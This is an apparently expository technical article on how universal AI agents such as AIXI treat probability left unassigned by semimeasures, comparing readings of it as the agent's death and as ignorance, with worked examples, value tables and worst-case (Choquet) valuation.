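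This solves the grain of truth problem in game theory. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if it gives positive probability to their actual strategies. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from the class. The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class, and it includes every computable strategy. The original problem concerned Bayesian players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues find that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to it, and they supply one.

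But the agent then receives arbitrary percepts and rewards from a stalled environment. Suppose a safe action is worth 0.52. Hypotheses with 80% of the weight give a risky action a value of 0.5, and those with the other 20% stall as soon as the agent takes it. If the oracle completes the stalled environments so that their value is v, the risky action is worth 0.4 + 0.2v. This ranges from 0.4, if the rewards the oracle supplies are all 0, to 0.6, if they are all 1. The agent takes the risk if v is above 0.6, although no hypothesis specifies those rewards.

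An agent can discover the mistake only by taking the risky action, because the stalled hypotheses lose weight when the real percepts differ from the invented ones. Leike and colleagues show that untested beliefs can cause serious problems even without stalled programs. In their example, two agents repeatedly play matching pennies, where the first wins if both choose the same side and the second wins otherwise. The first agent keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second wins only a third of the time. Neither ever changes, because each has a prior under which any deviation probably leads to zero reward forever. An oracle that gave stalled environments zero reward after every deviation would reinforce that belief.

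The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn the environment. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to one. The theorem holds for completed environments, so exploration can correct wrong beliefs about rewards, whether they come from the prior or the oracle.

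### Agents that predict themselves, and an oracle that leaves the gap open

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues apply reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates the whole history of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent's class of universes must therefore include universes that contain the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the class completed by a reflective oracle includes such universes, even when they contain several such agents with different priors.

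But they regard the completion as a conceptual departure from Solomonoff induction, because probability from stalled programs enters the mixture in a way that does not depend on how simple those programs are. They do not consider this a significant drawback for prediction if the real universe never stalls, since the convergence theorem and the loss bound still hold.

As an alternative, Meulemans and colleagues construct a reflective universal inductor oracle, which leaves the missing probability out. It answers questions about only one predictor, the universal mixture of all programs that use this oracle. Each question is whether the mixture's probability for a given next bit is greater than p. Stalled programs contribute nothing to that probability, so the two next-bit probabilities can add up to less than one, as they do for M. Meulemans and colleagues suggest assigning the remainder to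 a special symbol meaning that the universe, along with the agent, has ceased to exist.

Leaving the gap open has its own drawbacks. The oracle works for only one prior, so all agents that use it must share that prior. A program must also fix a maximum number of questions before it consults the oracle for its next bit. The existence proof needs this limit, which excludes programs like the one that defeated normalization above, whose search may never end. The limit also rules out optimal planning over an infinite future, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reflective oracles have neither restriction, and Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two approaches to future work.

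## Unassigned probability as the agent's death, 2016

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed that, for AIXI, missing probability is the chance that the agent ceases to exist, and worked out how this affects the agent's behaviour. On this reading, L is the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies at the next step. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopted the idea nearly ten years later.

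### AIXI and its rewards

At each step, AIXI chooses an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. A policy assigns an action to every history of actions and percepts. An environment assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the rest is L. AIXI mixes all lower semicomputable environments, weighting and updating them as M does its hypotheses.

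Rewards over an endless future could add up to infinity, so the agent multiplies the reward at step t by a discount weight γₜ, and these weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the sum of the remaining weights. A reward of 0.5 at every step forever therefore has a value of 0.5. AIXI always takes an action that maximizes value under its mixture.

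### Rewards earned before the end

"Expected reward" is ambiguous if the sequence of percepts may end. Marcus Hutter's original definition for an endless future, the iterative value, adds up the rewards over the first m steps, counting only histories that last for all m steps, and then lets m grow without limit. A history in which the agent collects rewards for a million steps and then dies therefore adds nothing to the value. The recursive value weights each reward by the probability that the agent lives to receive it.

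Leike and Hutter give an example in which an action's iterative value differs greatly from the reward the agent receives. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment then continues forever with rewards of 0. The agent receives a hundred times as much reward from α, but the iterative value of α is zero, so an agent that maximizes iterative value chooses β.

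Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which the danger recurs. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes the risky action receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on, so its recursive value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

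| How the agent values a policy | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 |
| Recursive value | 1 | 2/3 |
| Value after Solomonoff normalization | 1 | 2 |

The iterative value of the risky policy is zero because no agent survives an endless series of such risks. If every action carried a 1% risk, every policy would have an iterative value of zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Normalization, by contrast, removes the risk of death from the environment, so the risky action gives twice as much reward.

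In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) describes the iterative definition of value as a natural adaptation of the search methods used in programs for two-player games. The iterative and recursive values are equal for any measure, so the iterative definition causes trouble only when the sequence may end. Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value mainly because it is easier to compute. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the recursive total, but it can lower the iterative total because more histories end. For any chosen margin, some policy within that margin of the best recursive value is limit computable. For the iterative value, there are universal machines and margins for which no such policy is limit computable.

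Martin and colleagues use the recursive value, as does everything below.

### Death as a state with reward zero

Martin and colleagues define death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends with a percept, so an agent can do nothing further if its environment fails to return one. The definition covers any sequence of death probabilities, because for each sequence there is a semimeasure that leaves exactly those probabilities unassigned.

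A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever. The designer has to choose the reward for that percept. Martin and colleagues prove that missing probability is equivalent to such a state with a reward of 0.

The proof takes any environment μ and builds a second one, μ′, with one extra percept whose reward is 0. Wherever μ leaves probability L unassigned, μ′ gives that probability to the extra percept. Once the extra percept appears, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. The other percepts keep their probabilities, so μ′ is a measure.

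The value of a policy adds up, over all future steps k,

γₖ × (probability of each history up to step k) × (reward at step k in that history).

A history without the extra percept has the same probability and the same rewards in both environments. A history in which the agent has died by step k occurs only in μ′ and adds nothing to the sum because its reward at step k is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in μ as in μ′, so the same policies are best.

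Building a reward-maximizing agent on a semimeasure therefore implicitly sets the reward for death at 0. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards.

Suppose an agent knows its environment and one action leads to certain death. The value of that action is 0. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every action that lets the agent survive has a value below 0, so it chooses to die at once.

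These two theorems cover only certain, immediate death. Positive rewards do not make an agent avoid every risk. If the risky action in the perilous environment gave a reward of 4, always taking it would have a value of 4/3, and an agent that knew this would accept a 50% chance of death at every step.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose an agent is standing on a cliff. If it stays, it receives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever, and if it jumps, the sequence ends. Staying is worth 0.5 and jumping is worth 0, so the agent stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying is worth −0.5, but jumping is still worth 0 because an agent that receives no percept has no reward to subtract from, so the agent jumps.

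In most of decision theory, such a change would be harmless. Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best, provided that the environment is a measure.

Adding d to every reward changes the value of a policy from V to V + d × S, where S is the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls on steps the agent is alive for. In a measure, S is 1 for every policy, so all values change by the same amount. In a semimeasure, S is higher for safer policies, so a positive d favors staying alive and a negative d penalizes it.

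The effect begins well before the rewards become negative. In the perilous environment, S is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 for the safe action and 1.4 for the risky one. The safe policy is then worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47, so the agent switches to the risky policy.

Solomonoff normalization is undefined if jumping leaves no probability on further percepts, so we compare the remedies on a slightly different cliff. In this version, a jump ends the sequence with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands on a ledge where it receives a reward of 0.2 per step forever. Staying still gives a reward of 0.5 per step.

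| Treatment of the missing 0.9 | Value of jumping | Value of jumping after subtracting 1 | Best action before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unassigned | 0.02 | −0.08 | Stay, then jump |
| Death state with an explicit reward of 0 | 0.02 | −0.98 | Stay, stay |
| Solomonoff normalization | 0.2 | −0.8 | Stay, stay |
| Completion with percepts worth 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.62 | Stay, stay |

Staying is worth 0.5 before the subtraction and −0.5 after it. Each of the last three rows describes a measure, so every value falls by 1 and the order of the actions does not change. With the explicit death state, this requires subtracting 1 from the reward for death too. A completion must give each percept the same probability before and after the change. A reflective oracle meets this condition if the programs and the oracle stay the same and only the numbers attached to the percepts change.

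The treatments agree here about staying but disagree about how bad the jump is. Normalization removes the sensitivity to constants by ignoring a 90% chance of death. An explicit death state also removes the sensitivity, but it still takes that chance into account. A designer who reads L as death can therefore avoid the problem by assigning death an explicit value.

Subtracting a constant can also change how hard values are to compute. Wyeth and Hutter point out that if nonnegative rewards that include 0 have their signs reversed, an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from above, but typically not from below.

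Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect could serve as a safety device. An agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself enough to endanger people. They concede that a self-destructive agent would itself be a risk. The proposal also assumes that the agent expects its percepts to stop when it destroys itself. If it expected the negative rewards to continue, it would gain nothing by destroying itself.

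### Survival as evidence of safety

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is. If the true environment is computable and never ends, the convergence theorem implies that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero along its history. Martin and colleagues show that the estimate also tends to zero if the environment is dangerous.

A risky environment μ has a normalized version, μ_norm, which gives percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each new percept multiplies the weight of μ relative to μ_norm by 1 − L, where L is the risk of death that μ gave to that step. If the risk is 10% a step, the relative weight falls to 35% of its starting value after ten steps and to 0.5% after fifty. Only the agent's death could favour μ over μ_norm, and the agent never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is biased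 because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

The twin usually starts with less weight, because its description must include the instruction to normalize. If that instruction takes 20 bits, μ starts with about a million times the twin's weight. At a risk of 10% per step, their weights become equal after 132 steps.

The agent is then wrong to think that it has an even chance of being safe, but it had only about one chance in a million of living that long. A similar limit holds for all such environments. The probability of a history under μ is its probability under μ_norm times the product of the factors 1 − L. If we stop each history when this product first falls to 1/c or less, the stopped histories have a total probability under μ of at most 1/c. So in an environment that is actually dangerous, survival shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of c with probability at most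 1/c. An outside observer who started with the same odds and watched the agent survive would revise them in the same way.

To find the limit of AIXI's predictions, Martin and colleagues apply the convergence theorem to μ_norm. The theorem bounds the total difference between AIXI's predictions and those of μ_norm if μ_norm generates the percepts. The same bound holds under μ, because μ gives every history at most as much probability as μ_norm does. AIXI's predictions therefore converge to those of μ_norm, an environment that never ends.

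This limit is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies only if the agent lives forever. An agent that faces a 10% risk of death at every step has probability zero of doing so. If an agent does have a positive chance of living forever, then on almost all of its endless histories the true risks add up to a finite total, and so tend to zero. Survival can therefore mislead the agent only for a limited time, and only after a lucky run.

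AIXI learns in this way only about the actions it takes. If an agent on the cliff always stays, it receives the same percepts whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so the relative weights of the two hypotheses never change. The agent may become nearly certain that it will go on living and still give a high probability to dying if it jumps.

In the perilous environment, a small difference in initial weights can determine what the agent ends up believing. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the twin, in which the risky action always pays, and 1 − w to the version in which it kills half the time. Always taking the risky action is worth 2w + (2/3)(1 − w), which is more than the safe policy's value of 1 if w is above 1/4. An agent that starts with w = 0.2 always plays safe, so its w never changes. If it starts with w = 0.3, it takes the risk, and w rises to 0.46 if it survives once and 0.63 if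 it survives twice.

### What an agent loses by normalizing

An agent could normalize its mixture at every step from the beginning, and so never assign probability to an ending. It would lose little along its own history in the long run, because L tends to zero there anyway. Normalizing would hurt it mainly when it considers dangerous actions it has not yet tried.

Suppose that staying on the cliff pays 0.5 a step, and that the agent's hypotheses disagree about jumping. Those with 85% of the weight stop, those with 5% predict a reward of 0 forever, and those with 10% predict a soft landing and a reward of 1 forever. If the 85% is left unassigned, jumping is worth 0.1 a step. Normalization ignores the hypotheses that stop and rescales the remaining 15%, which raises the value of jumping to 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, so the agent jumps.

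The result depends on how the weight divides between hypotheses that stop and hypotheses that predict a reward of 0. If 60% of the weight stops and 30% predicts a reward of 0, normalization raises the value of jumping only from 0.1 to 0.25, and the agent stays. For every computable environment μ that may end, the death-state version μ′ is also computable, and its description is longer by at most a fixed number of bits. If there is no spare percept to represent death, μ′ can use a blank observation with reward 0. Normalization keeps these death-state hypotheses, so an agent that uses it can still avoid death, though how strongly it does so depends on the universal machine.

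The survival effect also occurs under normalization. Each ordinary percept the agent receives multiplies the weight of μ′ relative to μ_norm by 1 − L. The effect comes from Bayes' rule and would arise in any agent that considers environments where it might die.

For a variant of AIXI, normalization also has a clear benefit. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that uses M to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. If each reward copies the latest action, Lattimore and colleagues' result about selected bits implies that on some sequences of actions this agent never becomes sure of the rule. With normalization, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter add that the agent might never choose those sequences itself, so it might behave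 well even without normalization.

### Does the end of the sequence mean death?

All these results hold for any agent that maximizes reward under a semimeasure, whatever we call the missing probability. They don't establish that L resembles the chance that something destroys the agent. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this further claim, and Wyeth objects in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that it fails in both directions.

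Sequences can end when nothing has happened to the agent. They tend to end after histories with short descriptions, because a short program can then specify where to stop. The agent's destruction may be one such point, since it happens only once and is fairly easy to pick out, but there are many others. If 2^20 takes 12 fewer bits to describe than a typical number close to it, Wood and colleagues' lower bound on L is about 4,000 times as high at length 2^20 as at that nearby length. Wyeth finds it more natural to say that a model breaks down at such points than that the agent dies.

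A defender can reply that many of these false alarms are harmless. If the chance of an ending depends only on the time, it is the same for every action, so it works like extra discounting. This makes the agent a little less patient but does not make it avoid some actions as deadlier than others.

This reply does not cover endings that depend on what the agent does. Some hypotheses stop after a particular sequence of actions, and they have more weight if that sequence is simple, such as pressing the same button a thousand times. The agent therefore has a slight reason to avoid simple patterns of action if rewards are positive, and to follow them if rewards are negative, whether or not those patterns are dangerous.

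Wyeth's other objection is that the agent could expect its hardware to be destroyed and still expect more percepts. AIXI's hypotheses describe a world that the agent affects only through its actions, and AIXI itself is not part of that world. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI might predict that after its machine was destroyed its percepts would go blank, or that they would keep showing the room while its actions had no effect. Wyeth compares this with the way people imagine events after their own deaths.

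Martin and colleagues' equivalence theorem provides a partial answer. The agent values a future with a dark screen and a reward of 0 forever exactly as it values the end of the sequence, so its decisions don't depend on which of the two it expects.

There is also some reason to expect percepts to stop when the hardware does. A hypothesis might be a program that simulates the physical world and reads the percepts from a certain part of one machine's memory. If that memory is destroyed, the program has nothing left to read and may print nothing more unless it contains a further rule. But an equally short program might keep reading whatever now occupies the same place, so this argument does not settle how much of L reflects real danger.

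The defence is weakest when the agent expects rewards other than 0 after its destruction. If an agent on the cliff predicts that a broken reward channel would stay at its last value of 0.5, it would be indifferent between staying and smashing its own machine. If rewards are negative and the agent predicts that they will continue after its destruction, it has no motive for the self-destruction that Martin and colleagues' safety device depends on.

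If the agent's goal is something other than a sum of rewards, the death reading also requires someone to choose a value for every history at which the sequence could end. A sum of rewards has an obvious value when the sequence stops, which is the amount collected so far. Other goals may not. For example, if an agent's goal is to keep a bridge standing for a century and its percepts stop after ten years, the percepts do not show whether the bridge is still there.

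## Unassigned probability as ignorance, 2025

In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to goals other than a sum of rewards, so they had to decide how such an agent should value a history that stops. If the missing probability is read as the chance that the agent dies, the designer has to supply a value for every possible ending. If it instead reflects ignorance of what comes next, the agent needs a rule for acting under ignorance, and they studied the rule of assuming the worst. For ordinary non-negative rewards that include 0, this rule leads to the same decisions as the death reading, but for other rewards and goals the two can differ.

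### From strings to all events

A semimeasure's probabilities for finite strings aren't enough to calculate the expected value of every goal, because a goal may depend on an event that no fixed number of symbols is sure to settle, such as whether a 1 ever appears.

By Hay's theorem, a semimeasure ν that gives the empty string probability one fixes a single distribution P over finite and infinite sequences together, in which P(x) is the shortfall at the finite sequence x. Wyeth and Hutter derive the same P from standard measure theory and use it to define ν for any event S, meaning any reasonable set of infinite sequences:

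ν(S) = P(S) + the sum of P(x) over all finite x whose infinite continuations all belong to S.

So an ending at x counts towards S only if S would happen however the sequence went on.

They give the example of a process that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise flips a fair coin forever. The events "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" each have probability 1/4. But the event "the first bit is 0 or 1" has probability 1, because it includes every continuation of the empty string and so the 1/2 probability of printing nothing counts toward it. The probabilities of separate events can therefore add up to less than the probability that one of them happens.

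### The distributions that fit a semimeasure

The ignorance reading turns ν into a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter define the core of ν as the set of all ordinary distributions p over infinite sequences such that p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every event S. Informally, each member spreads the probability that ν leaves unassigned at a history over that history's continuations in some way. The agent attaches no weights to the members. Such models have a long history outside this field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

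In the three-program example (A prints 0 with weight 0.3, B prints 1 with weight 0.2, and C prints nothing with weight 0.5), the core contains every completion, including Solomonoff's. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* points out that a reflective oracle also picks one member of such a set for each machine. The measure mixture can fall outside the core because it discards A if A stops later, which lowers the probability of 0.

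### The Choquet integral

To choose an action, the agent has to get a single number out of all these distributions. For a quantity f that is never negative, the ordinary expected value equals the area under a curve that shows, for each level b, the probability that f is at least b. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, applies the same formula to a semimeasure:

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

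Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1. It pays at least 0.5 whatever happens, so the probability that the payoff reaches any level up to 0.5 is 1, including C's half. For levels between 0.5 and 1, only A's 0.3 counts. The integral is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

This is also the lowest expected value in the core. The worst distribution for the ticket holder puts all of C's half on the next bit being 1, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The Choquet integral and the lowest expected value agree in general because an ending at x counts towards "f is at least b" only if every continuation of x is worth at least b, that is, if the worst one is. The Choquet integral is therefore an average under P that gives each infinite sequence its own value and each finite sequence the value of its worst continuation. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already proved a result of this kind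 for finite sets of outcomes in *Additive Representations of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral* (1994). Wyeth's post describes a malevolent figure called Murphy, who receives the missing probability at each history and assigns it to the continuations where it does the most harm.

Two bets can have a higher worst-case value together than the sum of their separate worst-case values. A ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is 0 is worth 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is 1 is worth 0.2. Together they are worth 1, because one of them must pay. Schmeidler (1986) showed in *Integral representation without additivity* that a continuous rule for valuing bounded quantities is a Choquet integral exactly when the values of two quantities add up whenever the quantities never move in opposite directions. Under such a rule, additivity can fail only for hedges like this pair of tickets.

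### Why AIXI's usual value comes out the same

Suppose the possible rewards are a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation of any history then gives a reward of 0 at every later step, so its total is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent has already collected. If the agent dies, the recursive value also counts only those rewards. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the recursive value for every policy and environment.

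AIXI with such rewards therefore makes the same choices as an agent that ignores its own death but assumes the worst whenever a program stops making predictions.

The two readings can favor different actions once rewards can be negative. On the death reading, ending the sequence stops the negative rewards, so the agent may seek that ending. The worst-case rule assigns the missing probability to receiving the lowest possible reward forever, so no action can be worse than one that is certain to end the sequence. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0, and an agent on a cliff receives −0.5 at every step if it stays. Jumping ends the sequence, which is worth 0 on the death reading and −1 under the worst-case rule, so the agent jumps only on the death reading.

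Under the worst-case rule, adding a constant to every possible reward also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Every member of the core is an ordinary measure, so the constant shifts every expected value, including the lowest, by the same amount. The rule therefore removes the sensitivity to constants without adding an explicit death state.

### The perilous environment under each rule

In the perilous environment, the safe action 1 gives a reward of 1. The risky action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the sequence before giving the reward. The discount weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wyeth and Hutter give the values on the death reading and state that the Choquet integral for always choosing action 2 is higher than 2/3 if 0 is not a possible reward. The other values below are calculations from their definitions.

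Let r be the lowest possible reward and V the worst-case value of always choosing action 2. Half the time the agent receives 2, which contributes 1 after discounting, and then faces the same situation with half the discount weight left. The other half of the time it receives r forever. So

V = ½(1 + V/2) + ½r, which gives V = ⅔(1 + r).

| Treatment of the gap | Action 1 | Action 2 | Better action |
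|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Solomonoff normalization | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst case, rewards 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Any completion, rewards 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 4/3 to 2 | 2 |
| Worst case, rewards 0, 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Any completion, rewards 0, 1 and 2 possible | 1 | 2/3 to 2 | Either |

If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, ignorance is no reason to avoid action 2, since even the worst case gives 1 per step. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards reverses the choice, although the environment never gives 0. The choice switches when the lowest reward on the list, r, is 1/2. If the list also contained −100, action 2 would be worth −66.

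An uncomfortable feature of the worst-case rule is that the value of dying follows from the range of the reward signal, which a designer might have chosen for quite different reasons. The death reading instead requires the designer to think about what dying is worth.

The core also does not reflect a pattern that an observer would notice. Every reward in this environment equals the number of the action. A completion that continued this pattern after the programs stopped producing output would make action 2 worth 2, but the core also contains every completion that breaks the pattern.

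### Goals that are not sums of rewards

An agent with a general goal assigns a utility to each entire history. On the death reading, the designer must also supply utilities for finite histories, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility under P. The worst-case rule needs utilities only for infinite histories, because each finite history takes the utility of its worst infinite continuation.

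Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a bridge standing for a century, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. If its percepts stop after ten years, the worst-case rule gives that history a utility of 0, because the bridge falls before the century ends in some continuation. If they stop after 110 years with the bridge still up, the utility is 1, because nothing later can undo the success.

A worst-case agent is thus mathematically the same as an expected-utility agent that believes the sequence may end and values each ending at its worst continuation. But not every expected-utility agent that believes the sequence may end is equivalent to a worst-case agent. For example, a designer might want to give the ten-year history a utility of 0.1 because a tenth of the job is done, and no Choquet integral of the original goal produces that number. The death reading therefore allows more goals,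 but it requires the designer to make more decisions.

Both versions require the goal to be continuous, meaning that the best and worst continuations of a history get closer in value as the history grows. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the goal is continuous, but otherwise there may be none. In their example, an agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing. The goal of keeping a bridge standing for a century is continuous, but keeping it standing forever is not, because at any time the bridge may still last or fall.

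### Whether plans survive new evidence

A known problem with credal sets is that an agent using one may abandon its best plan after learning something new. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory of worst-case agents called infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, explained why in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose an agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule and then assumes the worst again. Its best plan before the update may have been a hedge across several possible futures. After the update only one future remains, so the agent may no longer prefer the hedge.

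A version of the three-program example illustrates the semimeasure case. Before any data arrive, program A, which prints only 0s, has probability 0.3; B, which prints only 1s, has 0.2; and C, which prints nothing, has 0.5. The agent has 0.6 in cash. If the first bit is 0, the agent can spend the cash on a ticket that pays 1 if the second bit is also 0.

If the agent plans to buy, Murphy puts C's half of the probability on a 0 followed by a 1, which leaves the agent with nothing. The plan is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, while planning not to buy keeps the 0.6 for certain. But if the agent drops C after seeing a 0, as M does, the only program left is A, which predicts that the ticket will pay, so the agent buys it even though planning not to was better.

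Wyeth and Hutter's definition avoids this reversal because its worst case ranges over whole histories, which include the agent's own later actions as well as its percepts. Murphy can therefore make the agent buy a losing ticket even if its policy was not to. C's half is then worth 0 under both plans, so not buying is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the agent plans to buy from the start. In general, a policy that is best at the beginning remains best after every history, except on a set of histories with probability zero. This consistency requires an odd kind of pessimism, since an agent usually knows its own plans.

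Kosoy's solution, described in AXRP, is to keep more information by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The first is a multiplier that records how probable the observed branch was, and the second is a constant that records the expected utility in the branches that did not happen. With these, an agent can update and still follow its original plan. In the example, it would refuse the ticket even after the first 0, because the ignorance that C represents would still affect its decision.

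### Approximating worst-case values

The worst-case rule has a computational advantage because fewer continuations remain as a history grows, so the value of the worst one can rise but never fall.

Take a history x whose worst continuation is worth 0.2. After another 0 the worst case improves to 0.5, and after a 1 it stays at 0.2. Suppose for simplicity that nothing later matters. The contribution of x to the value is then

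0.2 × (M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1)) + 0.5 × M(x0) + 0.2 × M(x1) = 0.2 × M(x) + 0.3 × M(x0).

Both terms have positive coefficients. As an algorithm improves its estimates of M from below, the estimated value can only rise.

If a designer who interprets L as death assigns a utility of 0.9 to an ending at x, the contribution becomes 0.9 × M(x) − 0.4 × M(x0) − 0.7 × M(x1). This value falls when the estimate of M(x0) rises.

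Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value is lower semicomputable if the environment is lower semicomputable and the goal is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. This holds for the value of a fixed computable policy and for the best value any policy can achieve. On the death reading, the result fails in general for negative rewards, because stopping is then better than some ways of continuing. Under the worst-case rule, adding a large enough constant makes bounded rewards non-negative without changing any decision.

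The gain does not extend to the agent's decisions. To choose an action, the agent must compare values, and two estimates that both keep rising do not show which limit is higher. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable. Their approximately optimal agent is limit computable, but it requires only limit computable values, so values approximable from below do not improve the result.

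Updating on a history also breaks approximation from below, because it divides values by the history's probability. The agent can skip this division, since the divisor is the same for every policy it compares and doesn't change their ranking. Wyeth and Hutter mention one use for approximation from below, which is to prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, converges. Even that result depends on the strength of AIXItl's proof system.

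### Should ignorance make an agent pessimistic?

Wyeth accepts that the missing probability is imprecise but, in the informal post, sees "no obvious philosophical reason" to be pessimistic about it. The later paper with Hutter also states that interpreting this probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

Kosoy defends pessimism mainly because it provides guarantees. In AXRP, she describes the aim of proving things about agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. The worst-case value gives one such guarantee, because the agent's expected utility is at least that high whichever distribution in the set is true. The agent still averages over many hypotheses in the usual Bayesian way, and assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. The worst-case value under M works the same way. It is the weighted average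 of the worst-case values for the individual programs, so A and B contribute their definite predictions and Murphy controls only C's share.

For M as a whole, however, the guarantee covers very little, because it doesn't apply when a computable measure generates the data. Every member of M's core gives each string at least as much probability as M does, so it dominates every computable measure, which no computable measure can do. The core therefore contains only noncomputable ways of completing a predictor. Kosoy's argument is stronger for a single hypothesis designed to describe only part of the world, which is the kind her theory uses for learning.

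The forum post *Knightian uncertainty* (the usual name for uncertainty without probabilities) disputes that the rule is cautious at all. In its example, you must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 | Win $10 |

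Drawer A has an expected value of $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Its lowest expected value is $3, against $2 for drawer B, so the worst-case rule recommends A. Choosing A raises the lowest expected value by $1 but brings a 99% chance of losing $1,000. The rule considers the worst box, but it averages over the outcomes within each box. The example assumes that you value money linearly, and someone who hates large losses could include that in their utilities. But it still shows that risk aversion cannot be the reason for treating silent programs differently from programs that predict a lottery.

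Wyeth suggests a technical argument for pessimism. If a history has a short description and an algorithm can find its worst continuation, which doesn't depend on the agent's actions, then a short program can print the expected percepts up to that history and produce the worst continuation from there. M already gives this program substantial weight, so an agent that uses M expects the worst to some degree without any special rule.

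The same argument works for the best outcome if an algorithm can find it. M would then resemble the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. In the perilous environment with 0 as a possible reward, action 2 has a worst expected value of 2/3 and a best of 2. A Hurwicz agent chooses action 2 unless it puts more than three quarters of the weight on the worst case, so this argument gives little support to pure pessimism.

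A reader commenting on Wyeth's post argues more modestly that giving the gap a mediocre value is justified, because AIXI cannot steer outcomes it cannot predict. Those outcomes will probably be about average, and much worse than the ones it can optimize. If the gap were valued at 0.5 a step, the two actions in the perilous environment would have exactly equal value.

### What ignorance implies for normalization

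Normalization ignores a real danger on the death reading, but there may be no such danger on the ignorance reading. In that case, Wyeth finds it fairly natural, if naive, to reassign the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions. The ignorance reading also offers an explanation of why M_norm learns the copying rule on every sequence that obeys it, while M does not. Those sequences include some that no computable measure describes well, which is the situation imprecise probability is meant for. Wyeth knows of no other sensible high-level explanation.

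The ignorance explanation supports filling the gap, but not specifically in Solomonoff's proportions. Splitting the gap evenly between 0 and 1 also gives a member of the core, even though that rule fails on the copying problem. In the perilous environment, normalization values action 2 at 2, the highest value of any completion, because the only reward that can follow the action is a 2. Normalization therefore treats the best outcome as certain when half the probability is unassigned, and ignorance about that half is a poor reason to do so.

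Wyeth and Hutter say there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and suggest looking for a normalization with a philosophical justification. Wyeth had sketched two candidates in a footnote to the post. One is to rescale each hypothesis that still makes predictions and then adjust the weights. This suits the ignorance reading because it removes the penalty for unassigned probability, but Lattimore and colleagues' proof for M_norm does not carry over to it.

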